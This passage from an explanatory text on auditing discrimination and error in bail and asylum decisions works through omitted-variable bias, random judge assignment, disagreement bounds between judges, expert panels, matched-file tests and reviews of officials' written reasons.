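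The difference between the raw gap and the disparity is omitted-variable bias, and there is an exact formula for it. Let s and r be a judge's release rates for safe and risky defendants. A group's release rate is s − m(s − r), where m is the share of that group who are risky. The raw gap uses each group's own m, while the disparity uses the overall m for both. Subtracting the disparity from the raw gap gives

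bias = (m_B − m_A) × [p_B × (s_A − r_A) + p_A × (s_B − r_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of all defendants. For Judge 1 this is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 points, and for Judge 2 it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 points. The bias disappears only if the groups are equally risky or if the judge's decisions are unrelated to risk. (More generally, the two terms in the square brackets could cancel, but only if the judge released risky defendants more readily than safe ones in one group.)

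Random assignment makes judges' overall rates comparable, but it does not remove this bias, because it gives every judge the same difference in risk between the groups. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) explains in its analysis of American asylum judges that, with complete random assignment between two judges, the difference in their average decisions is a fair estimate of the effect of getting one instead of the other. The same is not true of the difference between their racial gaps.

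### How random assignment supplies the missing base rates

An auditor can see how many defendants a judge released and how many of those committed misconduct. Of every 100 group B defendants, Judge 1 releases 68, of whom 48 are safe and 20 are risky. But the auditor cannot tell how many of the 32 detained defendants were safe, and without that number cannot calculate the release rate among safe defendants. The formula is

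release rate among safe defendants = (release rate × share of released defendants without misconduct) / (1 − m_B).

Only m_B is unknown. Random assignment makes it the same for every judge, so researchers can estimate it by combining evidence from all of them. A judge who released everyone would reveal it directly, because the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for the whole group.

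No judge released everyone, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the lenient ones. Suppose three other judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of group B, and 28%, 32% and 36% of the people they release commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by 4 points for each 10-point rise in the release rate, so it should be 40% for a judge who released everyone. The same method would give 20% for group A.

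The auditor can now adjust for the difference in risk by reweighting the released defendants. Each safe one gets the weight (1 − m) / (1 − m_g) and each risky one gets m / m_g, where m_g is the risk in their own group. If the two groups are the same size, m is 30%, and Judge 1's figures become

Group A: 64 × (0.7 / 0.8) + 10 × (0.3 / 0.2) = 71

Group B: 48 × (0.7 / 0.6) + 20 × (0.3 / 0.4) = 71

The adjusted release rate is 71% in both groups, so the 6-point gap disappears. Unlike the threshold test, this method does not assume that judges follow a cutoff or estimate risk accurately.

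### New York's bail judges

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges decided between November 2008 and November 2013. The courts assigned judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, so people arrested at the same time and place got a judge nearly at random. Lenient and strict judges saw defendants with broadly similar recorded characteristics, as one would expect from random assignment.

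Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The gap was 6.8 percentage points after adjusting for court and time. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants were risky. The counts in their worked example give the following release rates.

| | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe defendants | 85.5% | 83.1% | 2.4 points |
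| Risky defendants | 59.4% | 52.4% | 7.0 points |

About 39% of all defendants were risky, so the average disparity is 0.61 × 2.4 + 0.39 × 7.0, or 4.2 points. This is 62% of the 6.8-point gap. The omitted-variable formula accounts for the other 2.6 points, which equal the term in square brackets (about 0.28) times the 9-point difference in risk, allowing for rounding.

The 4.2-point average has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, but the two gaps it combines are much less certain. Averaged across judges, the gap among safe defendants (the equal-opportunity gap) is 2.7 points with a margin of error of about 6, so it could be zero. Combining the two gaps gives a more precise figure because errors in the estimated risk partly cancel. If the estimated risk for Black defendants is too high, their release rate will look too high among the safe and too low among the risky.

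The researchers estimated that 87% of judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants of equal risk. When they also controlled for criminal history and type of charge, the average disparity fell from 4.2 points to 3.5. They attribute the fall to included-variable bias, meaning that the added controls remove the part of the disparity that arises through those characteristics.

Raw gaps were still a useful warning sign. In New York, judges with large raw gaps generally had large disparities, so judges like Judge 2 were not typical. But in a simulation where every judge had to eliminate the raw gap, white defendants were nearly 2 percentage points less likely to be released than Black defendants of equal risk.

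### Equal thresholds or equal treatment of equal outcomes

The robust outcome test and the bail measure can produce opposite results for the same judge because they define discrimination differently. Gaebler and Goel, like Simoiu and colleagues, test whether officials used a different threshold for each group, while Arnold and colleagues test whether people who would have behaved identically had the same chance of release.

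Suppose the calibrated scores accurately estimate the chance that a defendant is safe, and a judge releases everyone with a score above 0.5. The recall rates from the section on case mix are then the release rates for safe defendants (83% in one group and 50% in the other), and the false positive rates are the release rates for risky defendants (50% and 17%). Both gaps are 33 points, so the bail measure gives a disparity of 33 points however it weights them, even though the judge applies the same threshold to both groups.

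Arnold and colleagues count this as disparate impact. Jung and colleagues would find no disparity, because they compare people with the same estimated risk. Their approach is persuasive when a judge has no better information. To close the gap, this judge would have to release some people in group B with lower scores than people detained in group A, or detain people in group A with higher scores than people released in group B.

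On the other hand, a safe defendant in group B is much more likely to go to jail than one in group A, and better information might prevent that. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a disparity is probably necessary to win a disparate impact case but may not be sufficient. Whether the court had a less discriminatory alternative could also matter.

To find out what caused the disparity in New York, they fitted a further model that does assume judges follow thresholds. They estimated that 65% of white defendants and 58% of Black defendants at the margin of release would commit misconduct. Judges therefore seem to have accepted more risk from white defendants, though the margin of error is about as large as the 7.4-point difference. They also found evidence of statistical discrimination, because Black defendants had a higher average risk and judges had less precise information about them.

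Equal thresholds would not have removed the disparity. In the model it was 4.7 points in favour of white defendants. When the researchers simulated releasing more Black defendants until the thresholds were equal, it became 4.2 points in favour of Black defendants. When they instead simulated releasing fewer white defendants, it was 0.6 points in favour of Black defendants.

### Objections to the bail measure

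The risk estimates depend on extrapolating to a hypothetical judge. The 4.2-point figure comes from a flexible curve that gives most weight to the most lenient judges. A straight line and a quadratic curve both gave 5.4 points.

Arnold and colleagues also calculated limits without extrapolating. If a judge releases 90% of a group, the 10% detained could all be safe or all be risky, so the group's risk must lie within a range 10 points wide. Using judges that lenient, they found a disparity between 3.5 and 7.3 points. Using judges who released 80%, they found one between 2.1 and 9.2 points. This is a strong reply for New York, where many judges were lenient. But if the most lenient judge in a court released only half the defendants, the range for risk would be 50 points wide.

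Rearrest is a doubtful measure of misconduct, as the COMPAS analysis by Fogliato and colleagues showed. Arnold and colleagues argue that their method will understate discrimination if unequal policing makes Black defendants look riskier than they are. They also repeated the analysis using only failure to appear in court, which depends less on policing, and found a disparity of 5.1 points. This check is particularly relevant because New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not appear.

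Judges may also have legitimate aims that the outcome does not capture. For example, a judge might care more about preventing violent crime than missed hearings. If such aims affect one race more than the other, the measure will count their effects as discrimination. Arnold and colleagues call this "omitted payoff bias", a term they take from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others. When they counted only rearrests for violent crime as misconduct, the disparity was 6.8 points, but the margin of error was about 28 points, too wide to tell whether concern about violence explains the gap.

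Release also often depends on whether the defendant can pay the bail a judge sets, and judges might have wrongly expected Black defendants to be able to pay more. The researchers therefore looked only at release without cash bail, and attributed 3.2 points of a 5.8-point gap to disparate impact.

The measure also takes the difference in risk between the groups as given, although discrimination in policing, housing or employment may have contributed to it. A court could have no disparity on this measure and still detain more Black defendants because of unfair treatment elsewhere.

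## Building a standard where no later outcome exists

Asylum officials rarely learn that a refusal was wrong. If police in the home country arrest a person whom a court sent back, the court will usually never hear of it. Even if the person comes to no harm, the fear may have been well founded, because not every real risk comes true. To judge the decisions, an auditor therefore has to compare officials with one another, ask experts to decide the same claims again, change one detail of a file and see whether the result changes, or examine the reasons officials gave.

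### What disagreement between judges proves

Suppose two judges get their cases at random from the same pool. One grants a share a of them and the other a smaller share b. Now imagine that both had decided every case in the pool. Let x be the share that only the first judge would grant, and y the share that only the second would grant. The cases that both would grant cancel out, so

a − b = x − y.

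The judges would disagree on x + y of the cases, which is at least x − y. They therefore disagree on at least a − b of the pool. If each case has one right answer, exactly one judge is wrong wherever they disagree, so

first judge's error rate + second judge's error rate ≥ a − b.

When the judges agree, both may be wrong, which can only raise the sum of their errors. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) developed this reasoning into a general method for courts that assign cases at random.

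The method gives a minimum, and the true figure can be far higher. Fischman illustrates this with two justices of the US Supreme Court, who vote on the same cases. In the terms from 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those two rates are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and the justices actually disagreed in 41%.

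The minimum falls if some claims have no single right answer. If officials may lawfully decide a share u of the claims either way, disagreement on those claims is not an error, and the two error rates must add up to at least a − b − u.

A court's average error rate is lowest if the share of claims that deserve a grant equals the median judge's grant rate. Each judge's error rate is then at least the difference between their grant rate and the median. Fischman gives the example of seven judges with equal caseloads who grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60%. If every claim has one right answer, they decide at least 12.9% of claims wrongly. If they never make a mistake, at least half of the claims must have no single right answer, because the strictest and most lenient judges' grant rates differ by 50 percentage points.

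### Grant rates in asylum cases

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) is the best-known application of such comparisons to asylum. It compares American immigration judges who sat in the same court and heard claimants of the same nationality between January 2000 and August 2004. The last column below applies the formula to the strictest and the most lenient judge in each comparison, assuming that each claim has one right answer.

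| Court and claimants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate | Minimum average error of the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 41.5% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 45.5% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 40.5% |

The figures do not show which judge was wrong. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding fairly while strict judges pull down the average.

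The study's main measure of inconsistency counts officials more readily where the average grant rate is low. It counts those whose grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office average, in relative terms. Asylum officers hear many claims before a judge does. In one region, only 3 of 42 officers were that far from the average for Chinese applicants, compared with 31 of 52 in another. But the average was 72% in the first region and 15% in the second. An officer in the first region had to grant less than 36% of claims to be counted, and even one who granted every claim would not have been counted as too lenient. An officer in the second region only had to fall below 7.5% or rise above 22.5%. The measure therefore exaggerates the contrast, although the second region was still inconsistent, with officers' grant rates ranging from 0% to 68%.

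Fischman applied his method to 2,593 claims by Chinese asylum seekers in New York in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 cases, grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. If every claim had one right answer, judges decided at least 20% wrongly. If a fifth of the claims were open, meaning that either decision was lawful, they decided at least 10% wrongly. Every decision could have been lawful only if about 84% of the claims were open. Two judges chosen at random would have disagreed on between 29% and 52% of the claims.

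Small caseloads inflate these minimums, just as small groups inflate the largest of many recall gaps, so Fischman subtracts an estimate of the spread due to chance. In New York, that spread was small compared with the actual differences.

Canadian figures look similar. According to the record on openparliament.ca, Rehaag told a parliamentary committee that one member of the Immigration and Refugee Board granted 19% of claims in 2017 and another granted 97%. Very large differences remained after he accounted for the claimants' countries and other factors. Double Aspect's *Federal Court Roulette* (2012) reports that he also found wide variation among Federal Court judges in more than 20,000 refugee cases filed between 2006 and 2010.

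### When judges agree because the bench has changed

In New York, grant rates still varied widely between judges in recent years. Schuettler (2025), in *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*, compared 63 judges from 2020 to November 2025. One allowed 3.9% of asylum seekers to stay and another allowed 96.5%, counting other forms of relief as grants. The Justice Department fired at least seven judges on December 1, 2025, and their grant rates had averaged 85.5%.

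Nationally, immigration judges denied 94.1% of asylum cases in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Part of the change came from new appointments. But of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters also denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by 33 percentage points on average. (Counts differ: Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen, in *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court*, put the national approval rate for 2026 at 2.1%, while TRAC has 5.5% for June. An auditor has to check which cases each figure includes.)

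These events show a serious limit of the disagreement bound, which can fall even as decisions become less accurate. If a government removes every lenient judge and the rest grant between 2% and 9% of claims, no two judges' grant rates differ by more than 7 points, so the bound is close to zero. But if 40% of the claims deserve asylum, every one of those judges wrongly refuses at least 31% of all claimants.

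An auditor could instead apply the same derivation to one judge in 2021 and 2026, but only if the two sets of cases came from the same pool and the law was the same. Neither is safe to assume, because both the claimants and the binding precedents changed over those five years.

### Checking that assignment was random

If strict judges get weaker cases, their grant rates can differ from other judges' without any error. According to Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, American immigration courts distributed cases to even out workloads, without regard to how strong the cases were. But some courts sent unaccompanied children to one designated judge, cases that came back to the court usually went to the judge who had them before, and administrators could assign cases by hand to correct imbalances.

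More recently, Benson, Coviello and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Representation in Immigration Courts*, describe a computerised system that assigns new cases on "a random rotational basis". Since 2021, however, some judges in New York have run faster dockets for recently arrived families. Those cases made up about 6% of the first hearings in their sample. An auditor should leave them out or compare only the judges who ran the faster dockets.

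The usual check is whether judges received cases with similar mixes of recorded characteristics. Fischman tested whether claimants' nationalities were evenly distributed across New York judges and got a p-value of 0.06, which is weak evidence that they were not. He suspected that judges had been active at different times of the year and that the nationalities of new claimants had shifted over that time. To reduce the problem, he limited the analysis to one court, one year and one nationality. He also excluded claims first raised after deportation proceedings had begun, because many of those claimants were in detention.

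Random assignment makes judges' caseloads comparable only in characteristics that were settled before the cases were assigned. Claimants were more likely to abandon or withdraw a claim when they drew a strict judge, so Fischman counted such claims as refusals instead of dropping them. A judge can also influence whether a claimant finds a lawyer, by postponing the hearing. When Benson and colleagues sent observers to randomly chosen hearings, judges postponed more often, and claimants became 13.7% more likely to have a lawyer within a year. In the data of Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, judges granted asylum to 45.6% of claimants with lawyers and 16.3% of those without. An auditor who controlled for representation because of this gap could remove part of the difference between judges that the audit was meant to find.

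The study of published decisions suggested that the Board in Canada may not assign cases at random. Rehaag adjusted for country of origin, but this helps only to the extent that claims from the same country are alike.

### Applying the bound to each group

The formula works separately for each group. Suppose two judges draw cases at random from both groups and have these grant rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
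|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Judge 2 | 50% | 20% |
| Minimum sum of their error rates | 10 points | 40 points |

The data show that which judge a claimant gets matters more in group B. Getting Judge 2 instead of Judge 1 lowers a claimant's average chance of success by 40 percentage points in group B and by 10 in group A. This is already a kind of unequal treatment by the court, even if neither judge intended it.

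The data do not establish that the judges made more mistakes about group B, because 10 and 40 are both minimums and the true figure for group A could be higher than group B's. The data also do not show whether the errors were wrongful grants or wrongful denials. If 60% of group B's claims deserve asylum, Judge 2 grants at most a third of the deserving ones. If only 20% do, Judge 2 may be right every time, and Judge 1 wrongly grants at least 40% of all group B claims. Judge 2's wider gap between the groups does not prove discrimination either, since a more accurate judge can have a larger raw gap, as the bail example showed.

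This method cannot detect prejudice that judges share. If both judges granted 60% of group A's claims and 20% of group B's, the minimum would be zero for each group, even if the groups deserved asylum equally often.

### Judges who grant equally often

Two judges can grant claims at the same rate but to different people, in which case the lower bound on disagreement implied by their grant rates is zero. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, found a way to measure this kind of disagreement in Canada's Federal Court. A refused claimant there must first get one judge's permission to proceed and then win a full hearing, often before a different judge.

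Suppose two judges each give permission to 20% of applicants. If the applicants the first judge approves win at the hearing more often than those the second approves, the first judge is better at picking strong cases. Norris combined many such comparisons in a statistical model. He estimated that two judges who approve the same share of applicants would disagree on 13.2% of cases, and that a similarly strict colleague would reject 58% of the applicants the average judge approves.

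A later version of *Judicial Errors* relies on fewer modelling assumptions and finds that judges disagree on at least 17% of these cases. That is 2.5 times the figure from existing methods, which implies a figure of about 7% for those methods. The difference is large given that the average approval rate was 14%.

The approach still requires the second judge to apply similar criteria and decide independently of the first. If both judges underrate the same group's claims, the second judge's decisions will seem to confirm the first's. Norris also found signs that most of the disagreement came from individual misjudgements rather than different views of the law. Such misjudgements do not necessarily differ between groups, so an auditor concerned with discrimination would have to repeat the analysis for each group.

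### Asking experts to decide again

Panels of experts can provide an opinion about each claim, which comparisons of judges do not. The auditor samples both granted and refused claims and removes the result, the judge's name, the written reasons and, where the claim does not depend on it, the claimant's group. Several experts then decide each claim independently. They should be able to answer that officials had to grant it, had to refuse it, or could have done either.

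Suppose officials granted 400 of 1,000 claims in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B. The panel reviews 100 grants and 100 refusals from each group and finds no open claims.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled grants that the panel would also grant | 90% | 90% |
| Sampled refusals that the panel would grant | 5% | 15% |
| Estimated deserving claims that officials granted | 360 | 180 |
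| Estimated deserving claims that officials refused | 30 | 120 |
| Officials' estimated recall against merit | 92% | 60% |

An audit of past decisions needs this recall, and auditors cannot calculate it from the record. A few refusals in the sample can change the estimate substantially, because each one stands for several others. The 15% for group B has a margin of error of 7 points, so the officials' recall for that group could be from about 51% to 74%, even if the panel made no mistakes.

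Mistakes by the expert panel can also make refusals look wrongful. If it accidentally approves 5% of undeserving claims, that alone could account for all 30 apparent wrongful refusals in group A and about a third of those in group B.

A panel also sees less than the judge did. Fischman lists the usual criticisms of asking judges to decide cases on paper: the judges hear no argument from either side, need not write an opinion, and know that nobody will suffer from the result. Audio recordings would help the panel assess testimony, but if the original judge cut the claimant short or refused to hear a witness, the panel would still be working from a record that the judge had weakened.

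Giving several judges the same files can show a lot about how they disagree. Norris describes a 1974 study by Partridge and Eldridge in which 50 American judges proposed sentences for identical cases. The sentences differed widely, but only a small part of the variation came from judges who were always harsh or always lenient, so comparing each judge's average would have missed most of it.

### How much do the experts agree?

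Before relying on a panel, an auditor has to measure how often its members agree. The simple percentage can overstate their consistency, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two experts each approve 10% of a set of claims. They both approve 3%, both reject 83% and disagree on the other 14%, so they agree on 86%. If each approved 10% at random, they would still agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

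kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.22, which most researchers would consider poor. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of claims that the experts approve. Chance agreement is then 0.18 and AC1 is 0.83, which looks excellent. The two statistics can differ this much whenever one answer is rare, as grants now are in American courts. An auditor should therefore publish the counts, and show separately how often the experts agree on the claims that at least one of them would grant. In this example, they agree on 3 of 17 such claims, or 18%.

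Experts can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may share a bias. For example, three experts who all distrust people who kept their sexual orientation secret will make the same errors about gay claimants.

### Estimating merit from the experts' votes

Medical researchers often have to evaluate several imperfect tests for a disease without a definitive one. They use latent-class models, which treat the true condition as a hidden variable and estimate it from the pattern of results. An auditor can use the same method to estimate the correct decision from experts' votes.

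Let m be the share of claims that deserve asylum. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the chances that each of three experts approves a deserving claim, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ the chances that each approves an undeserving one. If the experts' errors are independent once merit is known, the share of claims that all three approve is

m × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ + (1 − m) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃.

Each of the other seven vote patterns has a similar formula. The eight shares must add up to 100%, so they give seven independent equations, exactly enough to solve for the seven unknowns.

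Suppose three equally skilled experts vote on 1,000 claims with the following result.

| Experts who would grant | Claims |
|---|---|
| 3 | 154 |
| 2 | 134 |
| 1 | 199 |
| None | 513 |

The only solution in which the experts are usually right is that 300 claims deserve asylum and that each expert approves 80% of the deserving claims and 10% of the others. The only other solution is its mirror image, in which the experts are usually wrong. The auditor has recovered the error rates without learning which claims deserved asylum.

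The result depends entirely on the independence assumption. Suppose another 100 of the claims deserve asylum but have a feature that misleads every expert, such as a long delay before applying, so that each expert has only a 10% chance of approving them. The votes on these claims would look just like votes on undeserving ones, so the model would still estimate 300 deserving claims, although there were 400 and each expert's true recall was 62.5%. Adding more experts would not help if the same feature misled them too.

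Two experts' votes on one group of claims supply three independent figures, too few to determine the five unknowns, which are the share of deserving claims and each expert's two error rates. Combining two groups gives six figures for six unknowns, provided that the groups have different shares of deserving claims and each expert has the same error rates in both groups. Assuming equal error rates may be reasonable for a blood test, but in an audit for discrimination it means assuming that the experts themselves treat the groups alike.

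An auditor could also count the official's decision as one of the three votes, which would give the official's recall directly. But the official and the experts see much of the same evidence, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

### Asking which of two claims is stronger

People often find it easier to compare two things than to rate each one. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to test whether a model satisfies equalized odds. For each pair of cases in the test data, a person has judged which is better, and the test checks whether the model ranks them the same way.

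For yes-or-no decisions, the model ranks a pair correctly if it accepts the deserving case and rejects the undeserving one. Suppose it accepts 80% of deserving cases in group A and 60% in group B, and rejects 90% of undeserving cases in both. It then ranks 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs correctly when the deserving case comes from group A, and 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% when it comes from group B. Xi and colleagues proved that these figures are equal for every combination of groups if and only if the model satisfies equalized odds. The test needs about two pairs for every individually labelled case it would otherwise need.

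Under asylum law, however, a claim must meet a standard, and knowing that one claim is stronger than another does not show whether either meets it. Comparisons are more useful for the open claims, which officials may lawfully grant or refuse. If experts rank those claims by strength, an auditor can check whether officials granted equally strong claims at the same rate in each group. But when a pair includes claimants from different groups, the experts' own prejudices can directly affect the comparison, so the experts should not know which group each claimant belongs to.

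### Appeals as a second opinion

Using appeals takes less work than convening a panel because the second decision already exists. But appealed cases may not be representative, because people choose whether to appeal and courts choose which appeals to hear. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 100 claimants in each group and appeal judges never make a mistake. In group A, all 100 appeal, along with 300 people whose refusals were right. In group B, where few people can afford a lawyer, only 20 of the 100 appeal, along with 20 people whose refusals were right. Judges overturn 25% of the appealed refusals in group A and 50% in group B. An auditor might conclude that officials were less careful with group B, although they wrongly refused the same number of people in each group.

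Norris estimated how much this selection lowers the success rate in Canada. In his data, about 6% of the Board's refusals ended in success at the Federal Court. He estimates that 19.4% would have succeeded if every refused claimant had received a full hearing. About 7,700 more families would then have succeeded between 1995 and 2012.

Some people have had no appeal on the facts. *Unappealing* recounts that the Canadian Board began work in 1989 without its own appeal process, so refused claimants could turn only to the Federal Court. A court that defers to the official, as American courts now must on whether mistreatment was persecution, may also uphold a refusal that its judges would not have made.

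Appeal judges also disagree with one another. Rehaag testified that in 2017 one member of the Board's appeal division allowed 8.2% of refugee appeals and another allowed 61%. In Britain, *Inconsistency in asylum appeal adjudication* (Gill, Rotter and colleagues, 2015) found that results varied with the genders of the judge and the appellant and with where the appellant lived. An auditor who treated appeal results as correct could carry bias from the appeals into the assessment of the first decisions. Appeals are more useful for finding individual wrongful refusals, which the auditor can study for common causes, than for estimating each group's error rate.

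### Sending files that differ only in group

A matched-file test works without a judgment of merit, because two files that are identical except for the applicant's group should get the same decision, whatever the right decision is.

In the résumé experiment that Zhang and colleagues reanalysed, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. One résumé in each pair had a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other had a black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. The 3.2-point gap in callbacks had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for black-sounding ones.

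Assigning the names at random rules out hidden differences in qualifications, but the experiment measures only an average across employers. An employer who calls Emily and ignores Lakisha may have chosen at random between two similar applicants, so the experiment rarely proves that a particular employer discriminated. A name can also suggest social class, not just race.

Auditors could not lawfully file invented asylum claims, so a test of judges would have to use files the judges know are hypothetical. Judges who know they are being studied may be more careful.

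### Running the same file many times

Software removes some of these limits, because an auditor can submit both versions of a file to the same model as often as necessary. Suppose a language model approves one version of a file in 62 of 100 runs and the other in 48. The margin of error is 14 points, as large as the gap itself, so the difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 runs of each version, the margin falls to 4 points. The auditor can therefore establish that group membership affected the model's answer on one particular file, which is impossible with a human judge who sees it once. Repetition doesn't make the files more representative, though, because running ten files 10,000 times each still tests the model on only ten files.

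In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) used this approach to test language models as investors. Each model read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini varied the founder's name and university to indicate gender, origin and education. The study covered 248,400 requests to models from five providers over 13 months. In all 16 sets of runs, the models gave more money to founders from elite universities. In the last round, with six models and six pitches, the effect appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions came from one model.

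A fund might reply that a degree from an elite university is a legitimate sign of ability. The experiment shows that the university changed the decision, but deciding whether it should have requires a judgment about merit, which the design was supposed to avoid. An experiment that changed only the founder's gender would be easier to interpret.

Facchini also found that the results went out of date. Only one of the four models in the first round was still available under the same name a year later, and its preference for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. An agency that tested a model before using it on asylum files would need to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model. None of these results is evidence about human officials, who may have different prejudices from the model or none.

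### What matched files miss

Comparing matched files can reveal differential treatment but not most indirect discrimination. A matched test would have found no difference in treatment in *Griggs*, where the diploma rule applied to everyone, or in the harsh asylum office if the staff refused everyone who filed there.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that audits software for screening job applicants. The tool changes a candidate's sex, race and similar features to those of the favoured group, and flags the decision if the result changes. Barach tested it on American census records, treating a high income as the favourable decision. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap in acceptance rates considerably, but not enough to meet the American guideline that each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.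 The remaining features, such as education and weekly hours, still differed between the groups. Whether the remaining gap is unfair depends on whether those features are legitimate grounds for the decision, which the user decides and the tool does not check.

Asylum cases pose a more basic problem because belonging to a group can be the legal basis for the claim. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report the case of a gay Venezuelan man who told a Chicago court that police officers had kidnapped and sexually assaulted him. The judge refused asylum, finding among other things that the officers had acted on a personal grudge. If an auditor made a second version of the file in which the man was straight, the law could require different decisions on the two files.

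An auditor could keep the ground of the claim the same and change something irrelevant to it, such as the claimant's accent in a recording. The auditor could also pair different claims that experts consider equally strong, such as a gay man's and a political dissident's, but the test would then depend again on the experts' judgement of merit.

### Examining the reasons

Most Canadian refugee refusals are based on a finding that the claimant lied, so an audit of reasons can focus on how officials reached that finding. In *Investigating deception findings in Canadian refugee status rejections*, Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie (2025) carried out such an audit on 120 refusals from 2019 by 78 officials. They identified deception findings in 89 of the refusals (the paper gives 87 at one point).

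Three teams read the decisions. Law students recorded which kinds of evidence the official cited as signs of lying. Refugee lawyers then judged how much each kind supported the finding, by asking how much easier it would be to overturn the decision without it. Psychology students recorded the assumptions about human behaviour that the official's reasoning relied on.

| Sign of lying | Share of the 89 decisions | Strong enough alone, where officials cited it |
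|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent statements | 88% | 41% |
| Unpersuasive documents or witnesses | 67% | 7% |
| Implausible response to danger, such as a delay in fleeing | 38% | 18% |
| Manner or vagueness of testimony | 28% | 8% |

In 67% of the decisions, the official assumed that honest people can explain their own memories, motives or behaviour, such as why they gave a different date in an earlier interview. Evans Cameron and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often cannot, and that they invent plausible explanations when asked. An official who applied the assumption to everyone would still disadvantage groups whose members more often have trouble recalling events, such as survivors of torture. Matched files would not detect this form of indirect discrimination.

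To test reliability, each team coded another 30 decisions twice. Agreement measured by Gwet's AC1 was moderate or better for nearly every category. As the earlier example showed, AC1 can be high even when coders seldom agree on the rare answer. The study did not record claimants' gender or compare groups. Because it covered only refusals, it cannot show whether officials excused the same inconsistencies in claims they granted.

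### Is the same evidence held to the same standard?

A comparison between groups has to start from the testimony rather than the written reasons. Suppose that in each group, 100 claimants misstate the date of an arrest by about a month. Officials treat the error as a sign of lying for 20 claimants in group A and 50 in group B, and do not mention it in the other decisions.

| | Group A | Group B |
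|---|---|---|
| Decisions whose reasons mention the wrong date | 20 | 50 |
| Share of those in which it counted against the claimant | 100% | 100% |
| Transcripts that contain the wrong date | 100 | 100 |
| Share of those in which it counted against the claimant | 20% | 50% |

An auditor who read only the reasons would find that officials always held a wrong date against the claimant, whatever the group. To see how officials treated the groups differently, the auditor has to read the transcripts. The coders should mark the discrepancies before they learn the result, because a reader who knows that a claim failed will look harder for flaws in it.

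Even then, officials may have had a good reason for the difference. A wrong date matters less when a medical report supports the rest of the story, so the auditor must compare claims with similar supporting evidence. Officials may also have noticed something that a transcript does not capture, so some omitted-variable bias could remain, though on a smaller scale.

### The objection that reasons are rationalisations

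An official may decide on instinct and then look for a reason that will survive review. Evans Cameron and colleagues acknowledge this and draw conclusions only about the reasons officials gave, without claiming that those reasons caused the decisions.

The objection hardly matters for some purposes. Canadian officials must give a reasonable justification for a refusal, so a refusal is defective if its stated justification depends on a false belief about memory, even if the official's real motive was different.

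The objection is more serious for an audit of discrimination, but a comparison based on transcripts partly answers it. If officials decide to refuse people from group B and then look through the testimony for a justification, they will use small discrepancies against group B more often than against group A. The difference between 20% and 50% would appear whether the wrong date was the real reason for a refusal or an excuse.

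The comparison fails if officials choose excuses that nobody can check. For example, a transcript may not show whether a claimant was evasive. Officials cited the manner or vagueness of the testimony in more than a quarter of the deception findings that Evans Cameron and colleagues studied. Experts who didn't know the outcomes could at least listen to recordings of those hearings and say whether they had the same impression.

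## What an unexplained gap proves

Few auditors can carry out every check described so far. Hearings may have no transcripts, a court may not assign cases at random, and expert panels cost money. The audit then ends with a gap that has several possible causes, and researchers disagree about what should follow.

A gap can be evidence of discrimination without being proof. Suppose a fifth of all offices discriminate, and 80% of those have a gap as large as the one the auditor found. Suppose 40% of the other offices also have one, because of case mix or missing information. Then out of 100 offices, 16 discriminate and have the gap, and 32 have it for other reasons. Finding the gap should raise the auditor's estimate of the chance of discrimination from 20% to 33%. If such gaps were equally common in both kinds of office, finding one would not change the estimate.

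### The case against relying on error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023) that differences in error rates are poor evidence of discrimination because they depend partly on how risk is distributed within each group. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this argument and warn that trying to remove such differences can harm the people it is meant to protect.

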